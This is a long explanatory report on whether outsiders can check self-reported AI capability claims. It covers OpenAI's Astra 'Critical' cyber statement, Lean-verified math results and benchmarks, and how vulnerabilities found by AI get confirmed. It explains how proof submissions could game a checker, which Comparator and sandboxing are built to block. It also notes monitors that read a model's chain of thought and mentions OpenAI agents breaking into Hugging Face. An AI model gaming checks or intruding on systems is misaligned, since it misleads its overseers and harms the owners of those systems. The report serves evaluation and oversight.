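# Can a private, self-reported cyber evaluation of a frontier AI model be trusted when no system card is published?

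## What did OpenAI claim about Astra in August 2026, and what could outsiders see?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, including hacking. Usually the company picks the tests, runs them, scores them and announces the result itself, which is called a self-reported evaluation. The details normally appear in a system card, a document in which the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually on the day of release. If a company announces a result without a system card, readers have little evidence besides the announcement.

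In August 2026 OpenAI made two announcements about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presented ten results that an internal version of Astra had found. Each came with a proof file in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program checks step by step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the accompanying manuscripts ran to 249 pages and that the files contained no unproven steps. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on the company's own risk scale. Anyone could download the proof files and run the checker, but for the cyber claim outsiders had only a web page to read.

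### The text of 7 August

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is a few hundred words long. It begins by citing "internal evaluations" from the previous few days that indicated significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, meaning software work that a model does over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion "last night" (6 August) based on these results and some "expert assessments". It did not say who the experts were, whether they worked for the company, or what they had looked at.

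OpenAI then said that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, had reached the High level but not Critical, the level above it. It restated the two conditions for Critical and repeated its conclusion, this time calling the evaluations "preliminary". It added that Astra had played no part when other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Most of the remaining text concerns controls. OpenAI was introducing isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Monitors would read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and could interrupt risky activity.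 OpenAI also promised to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test the model. It did not name them, set a date, or promise that their findings would be public.

The text has no scores, task names, numbers of attempts or computing budgets, and no example of anything Astra did. OpenAI also did not identify which version of Astra it had tested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the company did not specify which of the two Critical conditions Astra might meet. Some of these omissions are easy to defend, because the conclusion was a day old and publishing a working attack on unpatched software would be reckless. Publishing the name of a test or the number of attempts would be much less dangerous.

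### "Critical", and "cannot rule out"

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who maintain the software do not yet know about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy in which the company defines its risk levels, has two alternative conditions for Critical cyber capability:

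- Across "many hardened real-world critical systems", and with no human intervention, a model with access to tools can find zero-days and turn them into functional exploits "of all severity levels".
- Given nothing more than a high-level goal, the model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

Either condition is enough. The first concerns many systems and every level of severity, so a single exploit, however impressive, would not meet it. "Hardened" means, roughly, that a system's makers or owners have added defences against attack, as the makers of a modern web browser do. The framework has no number for "many" and no list of critical systems, so careful people could disagree about whether the same results qualify a model. The threshold for High is lower. A model meets it by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened"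 targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

OpenAI staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, which combines them with other evidence in a "holistic judgment" rather than relying on a score alone. The group may determine that the model has crossed a threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for deeper research. "Cannot rule out" does not exactly match any of these outcomes. The closest provision in the framework has OpenAI start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal determination.

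Taken literally, the phrase describes the state of OpenAI's evidence. The company had argued that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical, but it could not yet argue the same for Astra. That would be true if Astra had reached the threshold, or if it were some way below it and the tests so far could not show as much. OpenAI attributed its doubt to "strong enough performance", which suggests a capable model, but a short or easy set of tests can also leave a developer unable to rule out Critical. OpenAI's framework makes ruling it out harder still, because it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later get more out of the model with better tools.

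The wording mattered because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August the company paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, and did not say whether it had specified safeguards and controls that meet the Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the first news report, described a slowdown in development and quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

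That report kept the wording "cannot rule out". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* dropped the qualification, saying Astra was delayed "after it reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* repeated the stronger claim, crediting Axios. OpenAI had not yet made that claim. It did so on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, after more evaluations, the company "now" believed Astra met the threshold. The later finding does not make the two August articles accurate, because OpenAI itself distinguished between the two claims and needed more than three weeks of further work before making the stronger one.

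### What a system card would normally contain

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, is a good example of what readers usually get. It covers the model's training data, its handling of harmful requests, its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and its performance on medical questions, then discusses the risk areas in the Preparedness Framework at length. For cybersecurity, it lists the tests, describes the tasks and scoring method for each, and gives results from two outside organisations.

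One kind of test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), in which the model attacks a program or server with a known weakness and succeeds by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI used 63 of these, chosen because an earlier model had rarely solved them, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 96.7%. A stronger model could score only slightly higher on this set, which is one way a developer can become unable to rule out greater capabilities.

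Exploit benchmarks start with a flaw that has already been found. ExploitGym has 869 such flaws, in the Linux kernel, V8 (the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser) and other programs. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and gets credit only if it builds an attack that runs unauthorised code.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, used a range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On a second range, with antivirus software on every machine, it never finished but reached step 21 of 23 three times. The institute cautioned that its ranges are smaller and simpler than real company networks.

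The test closest to the Critical threshold is VulnLMP, in which a model spends days looking for flaws in real, widely used software, including browsers, and trying to exploit them. If the model crashes a program with malformed input, OpenAI counts the crash only as a lead, because many crashes do nothing except stop the program. To break in, an attacker has to turn the crash into control over what the program reads or writes in memory, then use that control to run code, often past further defences designed to contain such attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control, but it never built a complete exploit. OpenAI thought the model was limited more by its judgement about which leads to pursue than by the breadth of its search, and counted the result as evidence that it was below Critical. From a similar paragraph about Astra, readers could have learned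 whether the new model had built a complete exploit or had only come closer than Sol.

Each of these results also depends on the harness, which is the set of software, tools, prompts and limits a tester uses to run the model. For the CTF tasks, OpenAI's harness was a Linux machine with common hacking tools and a way for the model to issue commands. For ExploitGym, OpenAI reported results under two-hour and six-hour limits. A score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness, because a tester can often raise the score by allowing more time or supplying better tools.

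A system card is still the developer's own account, and the developer can leave things out. But it gives readers details they can question, and the developer may have to correct it in public. OpenAI eventually published a card for Astra and corrected it on 22 September, revising the model's scores on a health test after discovering that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Existence, rate and absence

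Different kinds of claims about what a model can do need different evidence. An existence claim, that a model has done something at least once, needs only one confirmed case, however many attempts failed. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, made such a claim when it reported that the model had discovered a flaw that let users with read-only access to a widely deployed database alter and delete data.

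A rate claim concerns how often a model succeeds on a defined set of tasks at a stated cost. Irregular counted 19 successes in 197 challenges for the same model on FrontierCyber, a benchmark of zero-day discovery and exploitation in current products. Readers need to know how hard the challenges were and how much effort each one got to interpret that figure. Irregular's breakdown by difficulty shows that the model solved 5 of 44 easy challenges and none of the 9 in the hardest group.

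An absence claim is a claim that a model cannot do something or stays below a threshold. OpenAI made one when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical threshold and reported that the model could not produce a functional exploit of critical severity in any of the tested software projects in their standard configurations. Absence claims are the hardest to support because when a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out.

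OpenAI also gave no success rate for Astra's mathematical work, only claims that it had solved certain problems. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

On 7 August OpenAI declined to make an absence claim about Astra. It also made no existence claim, since it described no exploit, and no rate claim, since it gave no figures. Outsiders therefore had almost no way to refute the statement. If OpenAI's tests were inconclusive, "cannot rule out" would have been true that day even if Astra later turned out to be mediocre at hacking.

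### A launch with figures and no card

Three days after the Astra statement, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in finding zero-days and building exploits. Only vetted users could get it, through an access programme called Daybreak. This time OpenAI published numbers, most prominently that the model completed 95.0% of requests for advanced hacking work, against 57.3% for the previous cyber model and 1.5% for Sol with its normal safeguards. OpenAI built the test to measure how often a model responds instead of refusing, so these figures don't measure skill. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* rightly described the change as one of compliance, not raw intelligence.

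The results on skill were mixed, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on an internal test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting flaws in V8, Sol did better when each model had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. So even the margin between two models from the same company depended on how many turns they were given. OpenAI also reported two new vulnerabilities in V8, where Google had already issued a fix, and over 400 in an operating system kernel that it did not name.

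OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber reached the High risk level but not Critical, and that a system card with further evaluations would follow "at a later date", which it did not specify. OpenAI was therefore claiming that a model customers were already using lacked Critical capabilities, before it had published the fuller account of its tests.

Restricted access does not explain the wait, because OpenAI had published a card on 26 June for the limited preview of GPT-5.6. It published another on 6 August, the day before the Astra statement, with an update to the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber on 5 November, linked to the system card near the top of the page.

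### Private tasks, a private model, an unpublished report

"Private" can refer to three separate obstacles here, and outsiders can do different things about each. One is that the tasks are sometimes secret. OpenAI does not share the details of its VulnLMP runs, but other people could test GPT-5.6 Sol on their own tasks once it was on general release. One good reason to keep tasks secret is that published tasks may end up in a model's training data, allowing it to score well from memory.

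Outsiders can't run a private model, so public tasks don't help them evaluate it. The developer can still invite outside testers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and publish a detailed report.

Approved customers could use GPT-5.6-Cyber and form their own view of it. But OpenAI had not published its full report on why the model fell below Critical, which made that conclusion hard for anyone outside the company to check, including those customers.

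On 7 August, Astra was a private model and its report was unpublished. Outsiders could not tell whether the tasks used to evaluate it were also private, because OpenAI had not named any.

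## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

Outsiders could check Astra's ten theorems without access to the model, using software that OpenAI had not written.

To use Lean, a mathematician states a theorem in Lean's notation and then supplies a detailed proof. A program called the kernel checks each step. Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean.

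### Checking a stranger's proof

A Lean file can run code of its own while Lean compiles it, so a file from an unknown source needs careful handling. The organisation that develops Lean wrote a checker called Comparator for this purpose, originally to support competitions in which AI models submit proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to grade AI models on unsolved problems, and they list the ways of cheating that it blocks. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* sets out the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

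1. The person checking writes a trusted file. It contains the theorem and the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The submitter sends an untrusted file with the same theorem and an actual proof.
2. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which a program can change very little. Without the sandbox, hidden code in the submission could alter the trusted file or the verdict.
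3. Comparator checks that the two statements are identical, and so are all the definitions they depend on. This catches a submitter who proves an easier theorem that looks similar, or who keeps the wording but redefines a term (say, "prime") so that the theorem becomes trivial.
4. Comparator checks which axioms the proof uses. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the checker normally permits only Lean's three standard ones. A proof containing "sorry" fails here, because Lean treats the placeholder as an extra axiom. So does a proof that uses `native_decide`, a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel and that people know how to subvert.
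5. Comparator replays the whole submission through the kernel from scratch. This matters because a submitter can switch off kernel checking during compilation, so a file may compile without complaint and still contain a false step.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran each model in its own container with no network access and let only its Lean source text out. A model could tamper with its copy of Mathlib, but the changes would stay in the container.

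A submission that passes proves the theorem in the trusted file from the permitted axioms, provided that the checking software works. That software includes the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, which in turn rely on the operating system and hardware. Users can reduce their dependence on the kernel by having Comparator run a second one, called nanoda, so that a false proof would have to pass both. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public testing site, compares more than a dozen checkers on the same tests. Epoch AI, the research group behind Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects false acceptances to be exceedingly rare.

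### Does the theorem match the problem?

Comparator can only compare one formal statement with another. A person still has to judge whether the trusted statement faithfully translates the problem mathematicians care about, and a bad translation produces no error message.

Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks the submitter to fill in a blank with "true" or "false", then prove that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, is equivalent to whatever is in the blank. A submitter could instead write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. That proof would pass every automatic check without showing whether the hypothesis is true. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this problem by making models prove either the conjecture or its negation.

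Sometimes the original problem is ambiguous. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem (number 741 in Bloom's catalogue) whose answer depends on what "density" means. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved part of it under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

A problem's official wording also doesn't always match the version many experts have in mind. In September OpenAI announced that a later model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American judged that the model had solved the problem as written, but the proof depended on an outside force acting on the fluid, which many experts leave out.

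### Why the ten theorems don't depend on OpenAI's word

The ten results covered subjects from coding theory to quantum complexity. Two drew particular attention. One was a tighter limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and the other was the construction of a "non-sofic" group. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and mathematicians had wondered since 1999 whether simpler, finite structures could approximate every group in a particular way. Astra found a group that they can't approximate in that way.

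OpenAI said that its internal version of Astra found the arguments, people then used the same model to write the 249-page manuscript, and the model finally translated each argument into Lean. It said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text that developers bill for, at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the small technology firm noze, describes OpenAI's proof files. The main files contain no "sorry", no added axioms and no `native_decide`, and OpenAI included challenge files so that others could run Comparator. It also listed the twelve main formal statements, so somebody checking the translations can start with those instead of 249 pages. The repository's review status was "agent-reviewed", which noze took to mean that peer review had not yet begun.

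There is good reason to believe the theorems even without peer review. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a formally verified proof as one whose correctness "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". Even if OpenAI had exaggerated everything else in the announcement, the proof checker would give the same result.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had tried another internal model on ten research problems and published its attempts as ordinary written proofs. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said it had at first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. The mistake seems to have been honest, but it took outside experts to find it. Requiring a complete Lean proof of the right statement would have exposed the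 error before publication, because the model could not have produced one.

So the August files settle ten existence claims, provided the formal statements are right.

### What the proof files leave out

In an essay that grew out of a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complains that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled demonstrations. Adamczewski and Bloom divide this criticism into four problems: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human scaffolding and contamination. They add a fifth, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Tao was writing about the field in general, but the August release had all five problems to some degree.

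Reporting bias means that developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures. OpenAI called its ten results "a selection", but without a count of attempts, readers can't calculate a success rate. A pseudonymous Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Nobody has confirmed the rumour, and it deserves little weight. The proof files don't reveal the number of attempts, since they would look the same whether Astra had tried 12 problems or 5,000.

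The stated cost is also incomplete. OpenAI's $2,000 covers the tokens needed to find these ten solutions. It may not include unsuccessful attempts on other problems, and it leaves out training the model and the time of the staff who prepared the manuscript. Willison read the figure as the cost of each problem, though OpenAI's sentence gives it as a total.

Tao uses "scaffolding" to mean the help that people give a model along the way. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed that in the February experiment its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. In August OpenAI said that its system had generated the mathematical arguments, but it did not publish the prompts, so readers could not see how much direction the system had received. It did publish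 a narrative of how each proof came about, but explained there that the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", so the narrative is an account written afterwards rather than a log of the work.

The release did not show how much better Astra was than existing models. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models also made progress on the same ten problems once people knew which ones to try. The results are still real, but some of the achievement may lie in choosing problems that were within reach.

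### Old answers and old ideas

Contamination usually means that a model has seen the answer during training. The columnist Parmy Olson (2025) describes a related failure in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Other people had already published those solutions. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had located existing papers.

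Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different ability from solving the problem. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the mistake. If GPT-5 had translated those published proofs into Lean, Comparator would have accepted all of them, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not who thought of it first.

The August theorems were new, but there was a dispute over credit for the ideas in their proofs. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's manuscript presented the argument as its own. Miller called the pattern "completely systematic" and said it pointed to research misconduct.

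Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, had a milder complaint about how OpenAI publicized the non-sofic group. The key step of the proof combines ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit them in the manuscript, but the press release originally said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

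OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the sentence about progress. The reply did little to address Miller's accusation, which was about missing credit rather than an error in the proof. According to noze, though, the repository does credit two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing, and the manuscript acknowledges a mathematician who had independently found a counterexample to another of the ten conjectures.

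It is hard to judge from outside whether the omissions were deliberate, but an earlier OpenAI proof, announced in May, had similar ones. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped examine that proof, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the experts had recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the proof did not credit.

### Ten successes and a score of 3%

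Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to supply the missing figure, the number of problems attempted. From the 652 Erdős problems still open on the website, Bloom picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult, for a total of 68 conjectures. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet. A conjecture counted as solved only if Comparator accepted a Lean proof of it or of its negation.

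A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four systems, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI published these scores on 1 September.

The ten theorems are consistent with the 3% success rate because OpenAI selected the theorems afterwards from its successes, while the 3% covers every problem on a list fixed beforehand. A reader who knew only about the theorems might expect Astra to solve most hard problems, and one who knew only the 3% might doubt that the theorems were genuine. At a rate of 2 in 68, a developer would need to try about 340 problems to expect ten solutions. This is only an illustration, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how its problems compared in difficulty with Bloom's.

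The costs are also consistent, since a successful run was cheap in both cases. Astra's two successful runs on the benchmark cost $218 and $247, or roughly $110 to $140 each at the lower Sol prices that OpenAI used in August. OpenAI's $2,000 is $200 per theorem. But Astra's whole benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, because the failed attempts also used up their budgets.

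The 3% figure probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, mainly because a model had to find a proof and write it in Lean within the same budget. Formalisation can be an enormous job. The OpenAI proof from May took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it relied on a deep result not yet in Lean's library. In August, by contrast, Astra did its formalising separately, and OpenAI's $2,000 covered only finding the solutions.

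The list also left out problems that AI had already solved. Three Erdős problems were among the August results, and Bloom considers two of them, numbers 146 and 183, famous in their field. Because the list included only problems that were still open, Astra got no credit for them on the benchmark.

Larger budgets also helped. In further attempts with varying budgets and set-ups, Astra solved three more of the conjectures, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the three was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931. Astra had already solved it during the original run, but that solution cost $405, which was too much for it to count towards the score.

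Two successes in 68 conjectures are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 10% on problems of this kind. The two successes were not flukes, though, since Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, counting the extra attempts.

The success rate is very different on other problems. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems they have solved but not yet published, ran its third round in October. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 problems for $36 in total. The mathematicians' own solutions were all at most 12 pages long, and expert reviewers graded ordinary written proofs, so Astra did not have to use Lean. The reviewers found that only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations.

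By then OpenAI had started to publish its own figures on how many problems its models attempted. On 6 October it released hundreds of results from a later internal model, along with statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing effort and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI told Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This partly answers the question about human steering, at least for the newer model.

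According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 (9%). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or around 6% of the problems tried.

| Source | Model | Problems tried | Successes | Stated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Internal version of Astra | Not disclosed | 10 | About $2,000 in total for the successes |
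| Adamczewski and Bloom | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | Up to $300 per attempt |
| First Proof, October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | $36 in total |
| Leech and colleagues, on OpenAI's October release | Later internal model | About 4,000 | 372, including partial results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, on average |

The October release included more information about attempts than the August release, but gave weaker guarantees of correctness. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

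## Which hacking claims leave evidence that outsiders can check?

Developers can support some hacking claims with a test case, an input or short program that triggers the flaw whenever somebody runs it. This is almost as firm as a computer-checked proof of a mathematical theorem. Weaker kinds of evidence are, from strongest to weakest, a fix by the software's maintainers, an entry in a public vulnerability catalogue, a severity rating, and a bare count of flaws. OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August contained none of these, but OpenAI and Anthropic have offered most of them for other models.

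### A test case that anyone can rerun

A good test case crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired version. Programs crash for many reasons, but if the repair stops the crash, the test case almost certainly triggered the flaw in question.

In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, the model reads a description of a flaw and writes code to trigger it. A crash counts only if the same code does not crash the patched program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, reports Anthropic's finding that without this rule, when any crash counted, frontier models crashed the programs at least 95% of the time.

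Anyone who has the test case and both versions of the program can run this check, so it requires as little trust in the developer as a Lean proof does. It takes more preparation than checking a proof, because the tester needs the exact version that contained the flaw, often with the same settings. Somebody also has to judge how much the flaw matters, since many crashes are harmless. A test case that carries out a complete attack shows that the flaw can be exploited, but only in the set-up where it ran.

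Timing is a bigger difference. OpenAI could publish ten proofs at once because a proof doesn't endanger anybody, but a test case for an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes how maintainers of the Linux kernel (the operating system's core, unrelated to Lean's kernel) handle this. Reporters must never post the code or steps that trigger a potential security bug to the public mailing lists. They send those privately to the maintainers and post the fix publicly, with a description that omits how to exploit the bug. For bugs found with AI help, the fix goes out immediately, because several researchers tend to find the same bug within a day and secrecy would mostly delay the repair.

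Often only a few maintainers see the strongest evidence, and everyone else sees only the repair. A developer can at least publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, which later proves that the file existed when the fingerprint was published.

### What a repair proves

Maintainers know the code, can run the private test case, and usually have little reason to flatter an AI company. If they fix a flaw and credit whoever reported it, the flaw was very probably real.

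Software maintainers can also reject a report, as happened with curl, a widely used library for transferring data. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. In curl, the model found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four flaws that didn't exist. Epoch AI quotes curl's lead maintainer as seeing "no evidence" that the set-up was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools.

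Epoch AI's explanation is that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That is plausible, since curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before. If it is right, the result is weak evidence about the model's limits, because strong and weak models alike would find almost nothing in code with so few flaws left. The case is still valuable because people outside Anthropic assessed the model's reports, including the wrong ones.

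Maintainers of open-source software often don't see an AI model's incorrect findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started in June to help these maintainers. Security engineers review the AI's findings before passing them on. This spares volunteers a lot of work, but maintainers can't tell from the reports or the resulting repairs how often the model was wrong or how much the engineers contributed.

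### CVE numbers and the V8 flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw a number. The software's maker often assigns the number, and doing so confirms that it accepts the flaw as real. A number is weaker evidence than a repair because other bodies can also assign one, and they don't need a working test case. A number is also unremarkable in some projects. Linux was approaching a record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

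OpenAI credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to get past one of the engine's own defences. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix and assigned the number CVE-2026-15903 to one of the flaws. OpenAI gave no number for the other, so a reader could confirm only one of the two in the public record.

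The number also doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber found the flaw. OpenAI wrote that it used the model to investigate V8, but didn't say who chose the code to examine, how many attempts failed, or what the work cost.

Heelan disclosed much more than this in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan wrote that OpenAI's o3 found the Linux vulnerability with no extra tools or agent software, using only the standard interface that OpenAI sells to programmers. Heelan also reported having recently audited the same part of Linux by other means, so readers know that a person had picked a promising place to look. Anyone with access to o3 could try to repeat the result, but few people could try to repeat the V8 findings, because OpenAI limited GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users and did not publish its method.

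### Who decides that a flaw is severe?

A severity rating is most useful when it comes from the people responsible for the software. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them high severity. That is equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

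Mozilla later announced that Mythos Preview had helped it find a much larger number of vulnerabilities, 271, in Firefox 150. The news report *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150* noted that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, did not go into detail about their severity. Mozilla's count is better evidence than one from an AI company because Mozilla makes the browser, but without severity ratings, readers can't tell whether the 271 together are more serious than the 14.

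Even a careful severity rating can become outdated. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies that tested Mythos Preview on their own software, found that it could combine several low-severity bugs into a high-severity attack. A bug that looked minor may therefore deserve a higher rating once a model can combine it with others. Checking a proof with Lean's kernel requires no such judgement, because a proof is either valid or not.

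### Eighty-one flaws in Firefox

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, it said the model had produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla had classified as high severity. It said the model had also shown that 30 known issues were more severe than previously thought. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers both the tests and proposed fixes. Mozilla therefore had the strongest kind of evidence and could check each flaw itself.

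The public has less evidence to check. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) repeats a report by the news site Crypto Briefing that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159, the public notice of the flaws fixed in that release. The credit is Mozilla's own confirmation that OpenAI reported real flaws.

OpenAI says that there are 81 flaws and that Mozilla rated them all as high severity. Readers could check both claims against Mozilla's advisories as the fixes come out, and OpenAI would be taking a foolish risk if it misquoted Mozilla on something so easy to contradict. Even after Mozilla has fixed all the flaws, readers will still have to take OpenAI's word on whether GPT-6 Cyber found them and how much help it had.

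### The Linux exploits

OpenAI's figures for Linux were larger and harder to check. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated system that found flaws, built exploits for them and wrote patches. All 948 flaws in its headline figure allow local privilege escalation, which means someone with an ordinary account on a machine can take full control of it.

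*948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, gives a fuller account. AI agents chose the most promising 2.8 million lines of code, about 7% of the total, and then searched them for possible flaws. The system discarded false leads by writing trial exploits and running them on isolated virtual machines. It developed the successful ones into full exploits and wrote patches. People then checked every exploit and patch.

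| OpenAI's Linux figures | Number | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 | OpenAI |
| Working exploits that gave full control | 948 | OpenAI |
| Working exploits that leaked information | 291 | OpenAI |
| Critical findings passed to Linux developers, with proposed fixes | 304 | OpenAI and the Linux developers |
| Full-control exploits that also worked in a hardened set-up | 21 | OpenAI |

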